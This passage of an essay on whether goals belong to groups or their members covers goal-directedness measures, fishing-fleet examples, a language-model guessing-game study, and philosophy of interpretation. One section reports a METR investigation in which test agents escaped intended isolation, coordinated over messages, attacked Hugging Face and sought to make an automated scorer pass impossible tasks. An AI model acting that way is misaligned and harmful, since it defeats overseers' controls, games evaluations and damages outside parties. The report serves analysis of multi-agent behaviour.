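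where π_β picks actions with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and the average is over what the system actually does. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0.

Different goals can receive the same score. A boat that restrains its fishing in 88% of seasons scores 0.33 for each of three goals: the total catch, the other boat's catch and its own catch. Its own catch is included because the measure scores avoiding an outcome the same as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that gives avoidance a negative score. This would rule out the boat's own catch, but would not distinguish the total catch from the other boat's.

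MEG can be applied to one decision or several, so it can score a single member or a whole group. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a higher score for the group is not in itself evidence of a group goal. For example, if two independent boats each score 0.33 with respect to the total catch, they score 0.66 together.

When members' actions are correlated, the group's score can exceed the sum of its members' scores. Suppose two skippers must meet to haul a net, and either of two fishing grounds will do. They always meet, half the time in the north and half in the south. Each skipper alone seems to choose at random and scores 0 for meeting. The pair, treated as making one decision with four options, scores 0.69.

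The goal appears to belong only to the pair until the observer learns that both skippers follow the same weather forecast. Given the forecast, each skipper always goes where he will meet the other, so each now scores 0.69 by himself. The goal now appears to belong to the individual skippers rather than the pair because the observer has learned what they know.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The net example supports the narrower conclusion that the score depends on which variables the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues both introduce their methods with an example of a single mouse. The 2025 paper proposes future research on goal-directedness as something that emerges in systems of several agents, but does not settle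 how to compare a group with its members.

### Four experiments on a group

The next table gives the predictions of three hypotheses for four experiments, using the earlier examples. In the column for separate goals, each agent cares only about its own catch or profit. In the other two columns, the goal is the highest total.

| Experiment | Separate goals | Shared goal, separate decisions | One controller |
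| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay A a bonus of 2 whenever B restrains | B still restrains 27% of the time | B restrains 98% of the time, up from 88% | B restrains 98% of the time, up from 88% |
| Hold one Cournot firm a unit below its usual output | The other adds half a unit | The other adds one unit | The other adds one unit |
| Let skippers who always meet in the south, where the catch is half as large, agree on a joint move | They move north | They move north | No change, because they would already be in the north |
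| Tell only A where the fish are, with no contact between the skippers | B doesn't respond to the news | B doesn't respond to the news | B goes where the fish are, if the controller learns what A knows |

**Changing one agent's payoff.** A's bonus in the table depends only on what B does, so it gives A no reason to act differently. If A did act differently, a selfish B might respond to that, as the column players did in the matching-pennies experiment when the row player's payoff rose. If B responds to the bonus although A's behaviour has not changed, B's behaviour depends on A's payoff. The bonus also distinguishes skippers who want a large total catch from those who only dislike overfishing, because the second group would go on restraining 88% of the time. But a selfish B might also restrain more if A promised him a share of the bonus, and a controller whose goal is measured in tonnes of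 fish might ignore a bonus paid in money.

**Freezing one agent.** Selfish firms and cartel members both produce more when another firm's output is cut, so the observer has to measure how much more. Even that amount can mislead, because a team whose shared reward is the market's potential would add half a unit for each unit cut, just as selfish firms do. Selfish agents who sustain a cartel by threats may also retaliate instead of compensating, as the pricing programs did after a forced price cut.

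Freezing can also help locate a controller. If a boat still adapts to new payoffs after its skipper has stopped making decisions, someone else is controlling it. If switching off one radio stops every boat from adapting, that radio may have carried the orders, or the skippers may only have relied on it for news.

**Permitting joint deviations.** A move to the north would show that the skippers had not been able to plan together before. Both gain from the move, so it would not show that they share a goal. A better test of a shared goal is a plan that raises the total catch at one skipper's expense. Suppose each boat catches 3 tonnes, and a new plan would give A 7 and B 1. Skippers who want the highest total would accept, while a selfish B would refuse unless A gave him more than 2 tonnes in return.

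**Separating information.** If B responds to something that only A has been told, information must be passing between them. The channel could be, for example, a controller or a hidden radio link between two independent skippers.

### What correlated actions show

Suppose that each agent chooses on the basis of what both know, c, and otherwise only on private information and chance events that are independent of the other's. Then

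P(a,b|c) = P(a|c) × P(b|c).

The actions can still be strongly correlated overall, because both agents respond to c. But once the observer takes c into account, A's action provides no further information about B's. This holds only if c includes everything the agents have in common, such as past actions they have both seen.

If the equation fails, something else connects the agents. In the earlier example of the skippers with the net, a noisy controller sends both skippers north in 61% of seasons. It sends each of them north in 69% of seasons, and independent choices at that rate would bring both there in only 48%.

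The excess does not prove that a controller exists. A hidden signal recommending a direction to each skipper could produce the same frequencies, even if he were free to ignore it. Knowing the agents' payoffs sometimes helps to distinguish the two cases. In the original fishing game, no signal would give a selfish skipper a reason to show restraint for a season, because overfishing always earns him more. If such skippers showed restraint together, the observer would need another explanation, such as orders they could not refuse or the threat of punishment in later seasons.

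Independent actions, however, could come from either separate agents or a controller. In the first fishing example, even a noisy controller that maximises the total catch chooses independently for each boat. A controller that never changes its orders also produces no correlation, because the actions don't vary.

### Language-model agents in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether groups of language-model agents have a structure that their members lack individually. In the main experiment, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or one another's guesses. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond the same way, the total swings above and below the target,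 so a group needs members who respond differently.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The control instructions explained the game and recommended a binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The second set also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

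Riedl's measures use mutual information, I(X;Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One of them compares the whole group with its parts:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).

V_t is the group's error in round t, and X_{k,t} is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target. A positive S means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the members' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. A second measure estimates synergy in pairs, which is the information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses provide only in combination. A third measures how well three agents together predict the group's next error and compares this with the best pair among them.

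Such measures tend to be too high in short games, so Riedl compared them with values from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes stable roles. Another rearranged the order of rounds, which disrupts how agents respond to one another over time. Riedl also removed time trends and, in some tests, used a baseline of simulated agents that followed a fixed binary search.

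When groups were tested individually, only about 3.5% had a significantly positive S at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Combining the results of all the groups gave a highly significant value. The evidence for S therefore applies to the groups taken together, and the test can't reliably identify a particular group as a collective. Pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of control groups, 44% of groups with personas and 18% of groups with the additional instruction.

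The results also depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, the tests for pairwise synergy gave the following p-values.

| Baseline | Control | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear time trend removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Fixed binary search | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl prefers the binary-search baseline because it removes effects that agents would produce by following the feedback independently. Against that baseline, only the groups told to think about others showed synergy. But this conclusion reverses when the baseline changes, so it needs confirmation on other tasks.

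The three-agent measure gave a clearer result, with three agents' guesses predicting the group's next error only in groups told to think about others. In those groups, three agents predicted the error about as well as the best pair, so Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than to more complex combinations. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and even more consistently when they were also told to think about others.

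The instructions did not significantly change how often groups succeeded. Across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents duplicate) predicted success on its own, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Three succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and the instructions, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in at most 14%.

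*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses this study to show how researchers can test whether a group is more than the sum of its parts. Whether the group has a goal is a separate question. Riedl told every agent in the prompt that its goal was to help the group reach the number, so the experiment supplied the shared goal. In the third set of instructions, Riedl also asked agents to take complementary roles.

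Synergy can also arise between opponents. In matching pennies, if both coins are equally likely to show heads or tails, one coin alone gives no information about who wins, but the two together determine the winner. Riedl notes that simple learning systems can produce synergy and that it does not imply sophisticated cognition.

The design of the guessing game rules out a hidden controller. Each agent sees only its own instructions, its own past guesses and the group feedback, so the agents' next guesses are independent given those histories. In the third condition, the groups' integration comes from ten agents responding separately to the same feedback, though Riedl describes these groups as integrated, goal-directed units.

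### An incident with messages and reasoning

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) provides unusually rich evidence about a group because the investigators could read the agents' messages and written reasoning as well as their actions.

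OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for a way to make an automated scorer pass them anyway.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in task solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help other agents or the collective in 21. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

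The most common motive is compatible with separate goals. Each agent was trying to pass its own task, and information about the scorer could help all of them, so each had a reason to cooperate even if its goal did not include the others' results.

Some behaviour is better evidence of concern for the group. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw no attempts to free-ride. Several agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. This resembles the test in which a plan raises the total but leaves one member worse off, although the volunteers often had little to lose. Some believed they had already lost their chance of passing, and one reasoned that its own utility might be "already near zero". Another agent proposed a risky experiment but abandoned its own attempt because it judged the benefit too small to justify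 the danger to its task.

The messages also show joint planning. Agents assigned work, asked for approval and vetoed one another's plans. One coordinator sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active. But agents also ignored requests to wait, undid one another's work and argued about it, which is hard to reconcile with a single controller directing them all. All the main coordinators METR identified in the attack had stopped running by early on July 12th, and activity fell sharply. Many other agents stopped at the same time, so this was not a clean test of what the group would do without its coordinators.

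METR's findings are evidence that agents with similar individual goals planned together extensively and showed some willingness to help others to their own detriment. They don't show that all the agents shared a single goal. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so a tendency to help may have been part of each agent's own policy, but METR did not investigate this.

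Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of motive. METR relied heavily on an AI model to read the transcripts, and found that this model often adopted the agents' perspective. An agent's stated reason may also be incomplete. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it", which could reflect loyalty to the group or a habit of following others.

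### Copies of one model

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. Such agents may act alike without coordinating, because they have the same learned parameters, or weights, and so respond to similar situations in similar ways. METR describes two agents that separately introduced personal mailboxes on the message board, about five hours apart. Agents also often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense out of context. METR suggests that they may have had a shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models.

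The high participation rate is weaker evidence of a group decision than it first appears. Over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack, most of them after one agent reported a breakthrough. They may have agreed to act together, or each may have read that report and independently reached the same conclusion.

Shared weights can make agents look coordinated when they aren't. Suppose language models play the two skippers who must meet, with no contact between them. Half of the pairs run on a model that goes north 90% of the time, and the other half on a model that goes south 90% of the time. Across all pairs, each skipper goes north half the time, yet the two meet 82% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the two models would expect unconnected skippers to meet only half the time, and might infer a controller or a hidden signal. But among pairs that run on the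 same model, the two skippers choose independently.

An experimenter could test this by pairing one model with the other. Without communication, the skippers would then meet only 18% of the time. If they could communicate and met in most seasons, their similarity would no longer explain why they met.

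## What undetermined goals imply about group agency

Experiments on components can separate many explanations of a group's behaviour, but some pairs of explanations survive them all. Someone who values a team's total and plans as a member of the team, for example, acts just like part of a group that has this goal. A sceptic could use such cases to argue that the question has no answer:

1. A collective reward and a reward profile both fit all of the group's behaviour.
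2. Nothing except behaviour determines what a system's goals are.
3. Therefore, there is no fact about whether a goal belongs to the group or to its members.

### Whether both rewards fit all the behaviour

Some collective reward always fits a group's behavior in a single environment, but often no fixed reward fits its behavior in every environment, as with the two skippers who shared a boat.

The sceptic can reply that the reward, or the rule that turns it into actions, may change with the situation. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, any reward then fits the observed behaviour under some rule. But this is equally true of a lone person. If it proved that there is no fact about what a fleet wants, it would prove the same about a skipper, and the sceptic would have no individual goals to compare with the group's.

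The argument is more troubling when both explanations are reasonable. Suppose that in one fleet, an office calculates the best joint plan and radios each boat its part. In another, each skipper runs a copy of the same program on board, using the same information. The two fleets may behave identically on every lake. They still differ internally, since breaking the office computer stops every boat in the first fleet from adapting, while breaking one skipper's computer in the second affects only that skipper's boat. Whether this difference matters depends on what it takes for a system to have a goal.

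### Whether only behaviour counts

Interpretationists hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it assigns. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher Lewis (1974) lets the interpreter use much more than behaviour. He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of each part of his body and what would have happened in other circumstances, and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis would therefore accept the wiring of the two fleets as evidence.

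Lewis lists six principles that an interpretation should satisfy. One requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Another, the principle of charity, requires them to be roughly what ours would have been if we had lived his life.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, explains why the first of these is not enough. If two possible worlds differ only in ways that affect neither the evidence nor the behaviour of an agent, Karl, an interpreter can swap the values he places on them. The new interpretation has Karl longing for horrors he will never observe, but it rationalises his behaviour just as well. Multi-agent IRL likewise can't determine how an agent values things it can't influence.

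The principle of charity can sometimes settle such cases. Two selfish prisoners behave like two who both have the game's potential function as their reward, but the second pair would prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, even though each prisoner does worse under it. Few of us would want that in their place, so charity favours the selfish interpretation. Charity is less helpful with radars or pricing programs, because we have little idea what we would want in their place.

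Lewis doubts that two different interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that a principle was missing. But he accepts that Karl's attitudes may be indeterminate when no interpretation fits perfectly and several compromises are equally good.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, is more willing to accept ties. His example is a grid of 900 dots, printed as alternating black and white bars with some dots changed at random. The bars are a real pattern if describing the grid as bars with listed exceptions takes less information than listing every dot. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are similarly real because they let us predict behaviour that would be too complicated to predict from physics.

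The same data can contain several patterns. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Each predicts her well and treats his own failures as noise, and neither can use the other's successes to improve. Dennett concludes that there can be "two different, but equally real, patterns" and no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs. This only partly supports the sceptic, since both patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them.

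Dennett's Brown and Jones sometimes make different predictions, unlike the rival explanations of a potential game. Dennett also mentions a closer parallel, in which two people agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Similarly, two skippers who always meet in the south, where they catch half as much, are making a mistake if the pair's goal is the largest catch, but not if each is only responding to where the other goes.

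Another view is that goals depend on mechanism. Dennett describes the philosopher Jerry Fodor as holding that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. For groups, this suggests that a goal belongs to whatever system contains a representation of it that guides action. The first fleet's goal would then belong to the office, and the second fleet's to each boat.

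But a system can follow a principle it doesn't represent. Dennett's example is a bird's wing, whose design respects aerodynamics without containing a statement of it. Suppose a fleet has adjusted each boat's quota by trial and error for decades, keeping the changes after which the fleet prospered. It may now land the largest catch the lake can sustain, although no skipper or document mentions the total. On the representational view, nobody has the goal of a large total catch. An interpretationist could attribute that goal to the fleet, especially if the fleet would adjust its quotas again on a new lake.

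### Whether both attributions can be true

Even if both rewards fit the behaviour and nothing else counts as evidence, the sceptic's conclusion doesn't follow, because a fleet and its skippers are different subjects and can have different goals. The fleet may have the goal of a large total catch while each skipper wants only a large catch of his own, just as a company can seek profit while its staff want their wages.

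The potential and the prisoners' welfare rank the outcomes in opposite orders. No change of scale can reverse a ranking, so the two descriptions cannot be treated as different scales for measuring the same thing. Dennett attributes the analogy with scales to the philosopher Donald Davidson, who pointed out that a temperature of 32° Fahrenheit does not contradict one of 0° Celsius. Dennett thinks the analogy fails when interpretations disagree about something substantial.

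Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, offers two ways to describe someone whose best interpretations conflict. We can attribute only the attitudes on which all the interpretations agree or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them assigns. On the cautious option, a prisoner definitely prefers to defect whatever the other does. On the daring option, he has contradictory desires, because he prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection and also prefers the reverse. The contradiction disappears if the preference for mutual defection belongs to the pair and the preference for mutual cooperation belongs to each prisoner, but someone who wants to help them must still decide whose preference to serve.

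### Groups that reject what their members believe

Some philosophers argue that certain groups have attitudes of their own, which don't simply reflect their members' attitudes. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) starts from a puzzle that legal scholars found in how courts vote. In the puzzle, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care.

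| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant wins two votes to one if the court votes on the verdict, but loses if it votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results. Pettit calls the choice between these procedures the discursive dilemma, because a group can't guarantee that it will both follow its members' views on every question and hold consistent views itself.

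Changing the number of votes required doesn't help. Suppose the court uses the same threshold for every statement and must accept either the statement or its denial. If two votes are enough, the court accepts both premises and denies the conclusion. If two votes are not enough, the court must accept the denial of any statement that gets two votes, so it sides with the minority on every question. It then finds that the defendant did not cause the harm and had no duty of care, but is liable.

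A group may even do what every member opposes. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker thinks a different one of these conditions is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition passes by two votes to one, so a group that decides by voting on the conditions separately gives up the pay rise. An observer who inferred the workers' rewards from this decision might wrongly conclude that each of them favoured it.

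Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) develops this reasoning into a case for group agents that cannot be reduced to their members in any simple way. Suppose that in a second court, judges A and B answer no to every question and judge C answers yes to every question. The judges' votes on liability are the same as before, but a court that reasons from its premises now finds for the defendant. The judges' views on liability alone therefore don't determine the court's conclusion, which depends on their views on all the questions and on the procedure.

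Individualists can accept all of this and still deny that the group is anything more than its members. An observer who knew every judge's answers and the voting procedure could calculate the verdict. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's main inference is invalid. Even if a group believes something that few of its members believe, and its belief on one question depends on their views about others, its beliefs may still be predictable from facts about the members.

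Another individualist objection is that members vote strategically. If judge A expects the court to reason from its premises, he can falsely deny that the defendant caused the harm. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and he gets the verdict he wants. Treating the court's finding as the sincere belief of a group would hide the strategic vote that explains it. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that the conditions List and Pettit place on group judgements are not natural, either as descriptions of how groups judge or as rules for how they should.

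These replies show that a decision every member opposes can be fully explained in terms of individuals. Each worker may dislike the pay sacrifice but care more about keeping to the agreed procedure. But the replies don't refute the claim that the group has a goal. A chess program may have the goal of winning even if an engineer could calculate each move from its code.

### A majority with no consistent ranking

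The court's beliefs were inconsistent. Majority voting can also produce inconsistent preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three skippers must fish together and rank three fishing grounds as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipper A | North | South | East |
| Skipper B | South | East | North |
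| Skipper C | East | North | South |

A and C prefer north to south, A and B prefer south to east, and B and C prefer east to north. If the fleet votes on two grounds at a time, it chooses north over south, south over east, and east over north. No collective reward that depends only on where the fleet goes can fit these choices, because it would have to be higher for north than south, higher for south than east, and higher for east than north.

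Here the individuals' goals are much easier to identify than usual. Suppose an observer sees only the fleet's three choices, but knows that three skippers with no ties in their rankings voted honestly. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the choices. The three choices needed at least two votes each, or at least six in total, so each skipper must have agreed with exactly two choices and each choice must have had exactly two supporters. Only the three rankings in the table meet these conditions. The observer can therefore work out the exact rankings, but not which skipper has which.

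An observer could still attribute a goal to the fleet by letting the goal depend on the agenda, but such a goal would fit any set of choices. For example, the fleet might value north more when the alternative is south than when it is east. With ten grounds there are 45 pairs, and only about one in 10 million possible patterns of choices fits a single ranking, so an observer who found such a pattern would have learned something about the fleet. A goal that can differ for every pair gives no prediction for the last choice, even after the observer has seen the other 44.

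Attributing a simpler goal to the fleet can still lead to wrong predictions. If the skippers first vote between two grounds and then between the winner and the third, the ground they consider last always wins. The fleet behaves as if it wanted to go wherever someone suggested last. But if C came to prefer north to the other two, north would win whatever order they voted in. An observer could predict this from C's change of mind and the voting rule, but not from the fleet's supposed goal.

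The fleet's goal could instead be to do what most of its members want. This goal predicts the effect of C's change of mind, but only once the observer knows what each skipper wants. The group-level goal then adds a rule for combining the members' preferences, and all the information about fishing grounds comes from the individuals.

A group can also make itself consistent because, as Pettit points out, its earlier decisions may commit it on later questions. Having chosen north over south and south over east, the fleet could regard itself as bound to choose north over east, although B and C would vote the other way. Its choices would then fit one ranking, and an observer could predict them without knowing about the skippers. But that ranking is also A's, so the fleet would look as if A were in charge. If the first two votes had been south against east and east against north, the fleet would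 have adopted B's ranking.

### Choosing the level that predicts best

A pragmatic answer to the sceptic is to attribute goals at whichever level predicts behaviour in new situations with fewer assumptions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong post, interprets Dennett similarly. It treats the predictive success of attributing beliefs and desires to a system as objective, at least relative to a given observer. A commenter on the post asks what in a system's mechanics would make such predictions hold in unfamiliar situations. So even someone who thinks that goals are patterns in behaviour has a reason to examine those mechanics.

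Dennett's way of measuring patterns shows how the comparison might work. Suppose ten boats each decide every season whether to restrain its catch. Five restrain in 98% of seasons and five in 78%, so the average is 88%. An observer can record every decision separately, or shorten the record by using either one rate for the whole fleet or a separate rate for each boat. The table gives the length of each record in bits, including about ½log₂(n) bits to state each rate estimated from n decisions.

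| Seasons observed | Every decision separately | One rate for the fleet | A rate for each boat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 200 | 110 | 112 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 534 | 484 |

After 20 seasons, the single rate gives a slightly shorter record, but after 100, the differences between boats are worth describing. The better description therefore depends partly on how much data the observer has.

However, the table compares levels of detail and doesn't show who has the goal. The ten rates could come from ten skippers, each with his own distaste for overfishing, or from one noisy controller whose collective reward weights each boat's restraint differently. Both explanations use ten numbers and make the same predictions.

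How many assumptions a theory makes also depends on the observer's vocabulary. Lewis points out that any theory can be written as a single short axiom if we invent a word that means "such that the theory is true". He therefore proposes comparing theories only when their basic terms refer to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. This rule would count against the hypothesis that the fleet values north over south on some agendas and not on others. It is less useful for choosing between "each skipper wants a large total catch" and "the fleet wants a large total catch", since both use the same ordinary terms.

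If two levels predict equally well with equally few assumptions, the pragmatic rule doesn't determine which to use. Dennett would leave the choice to the observer's purposes, and Lewis would look for an overlooked constraint. The choice can still have practical consequences. An adviser who took the potential to be the prisoners' common good would be content to see them both defect, while one who relied on their separate payoffs would look for a way to help them cooperate. If no such way ever exists, the two advisers will always make the same predictions but still disagree about whether the prisoners are badly off.
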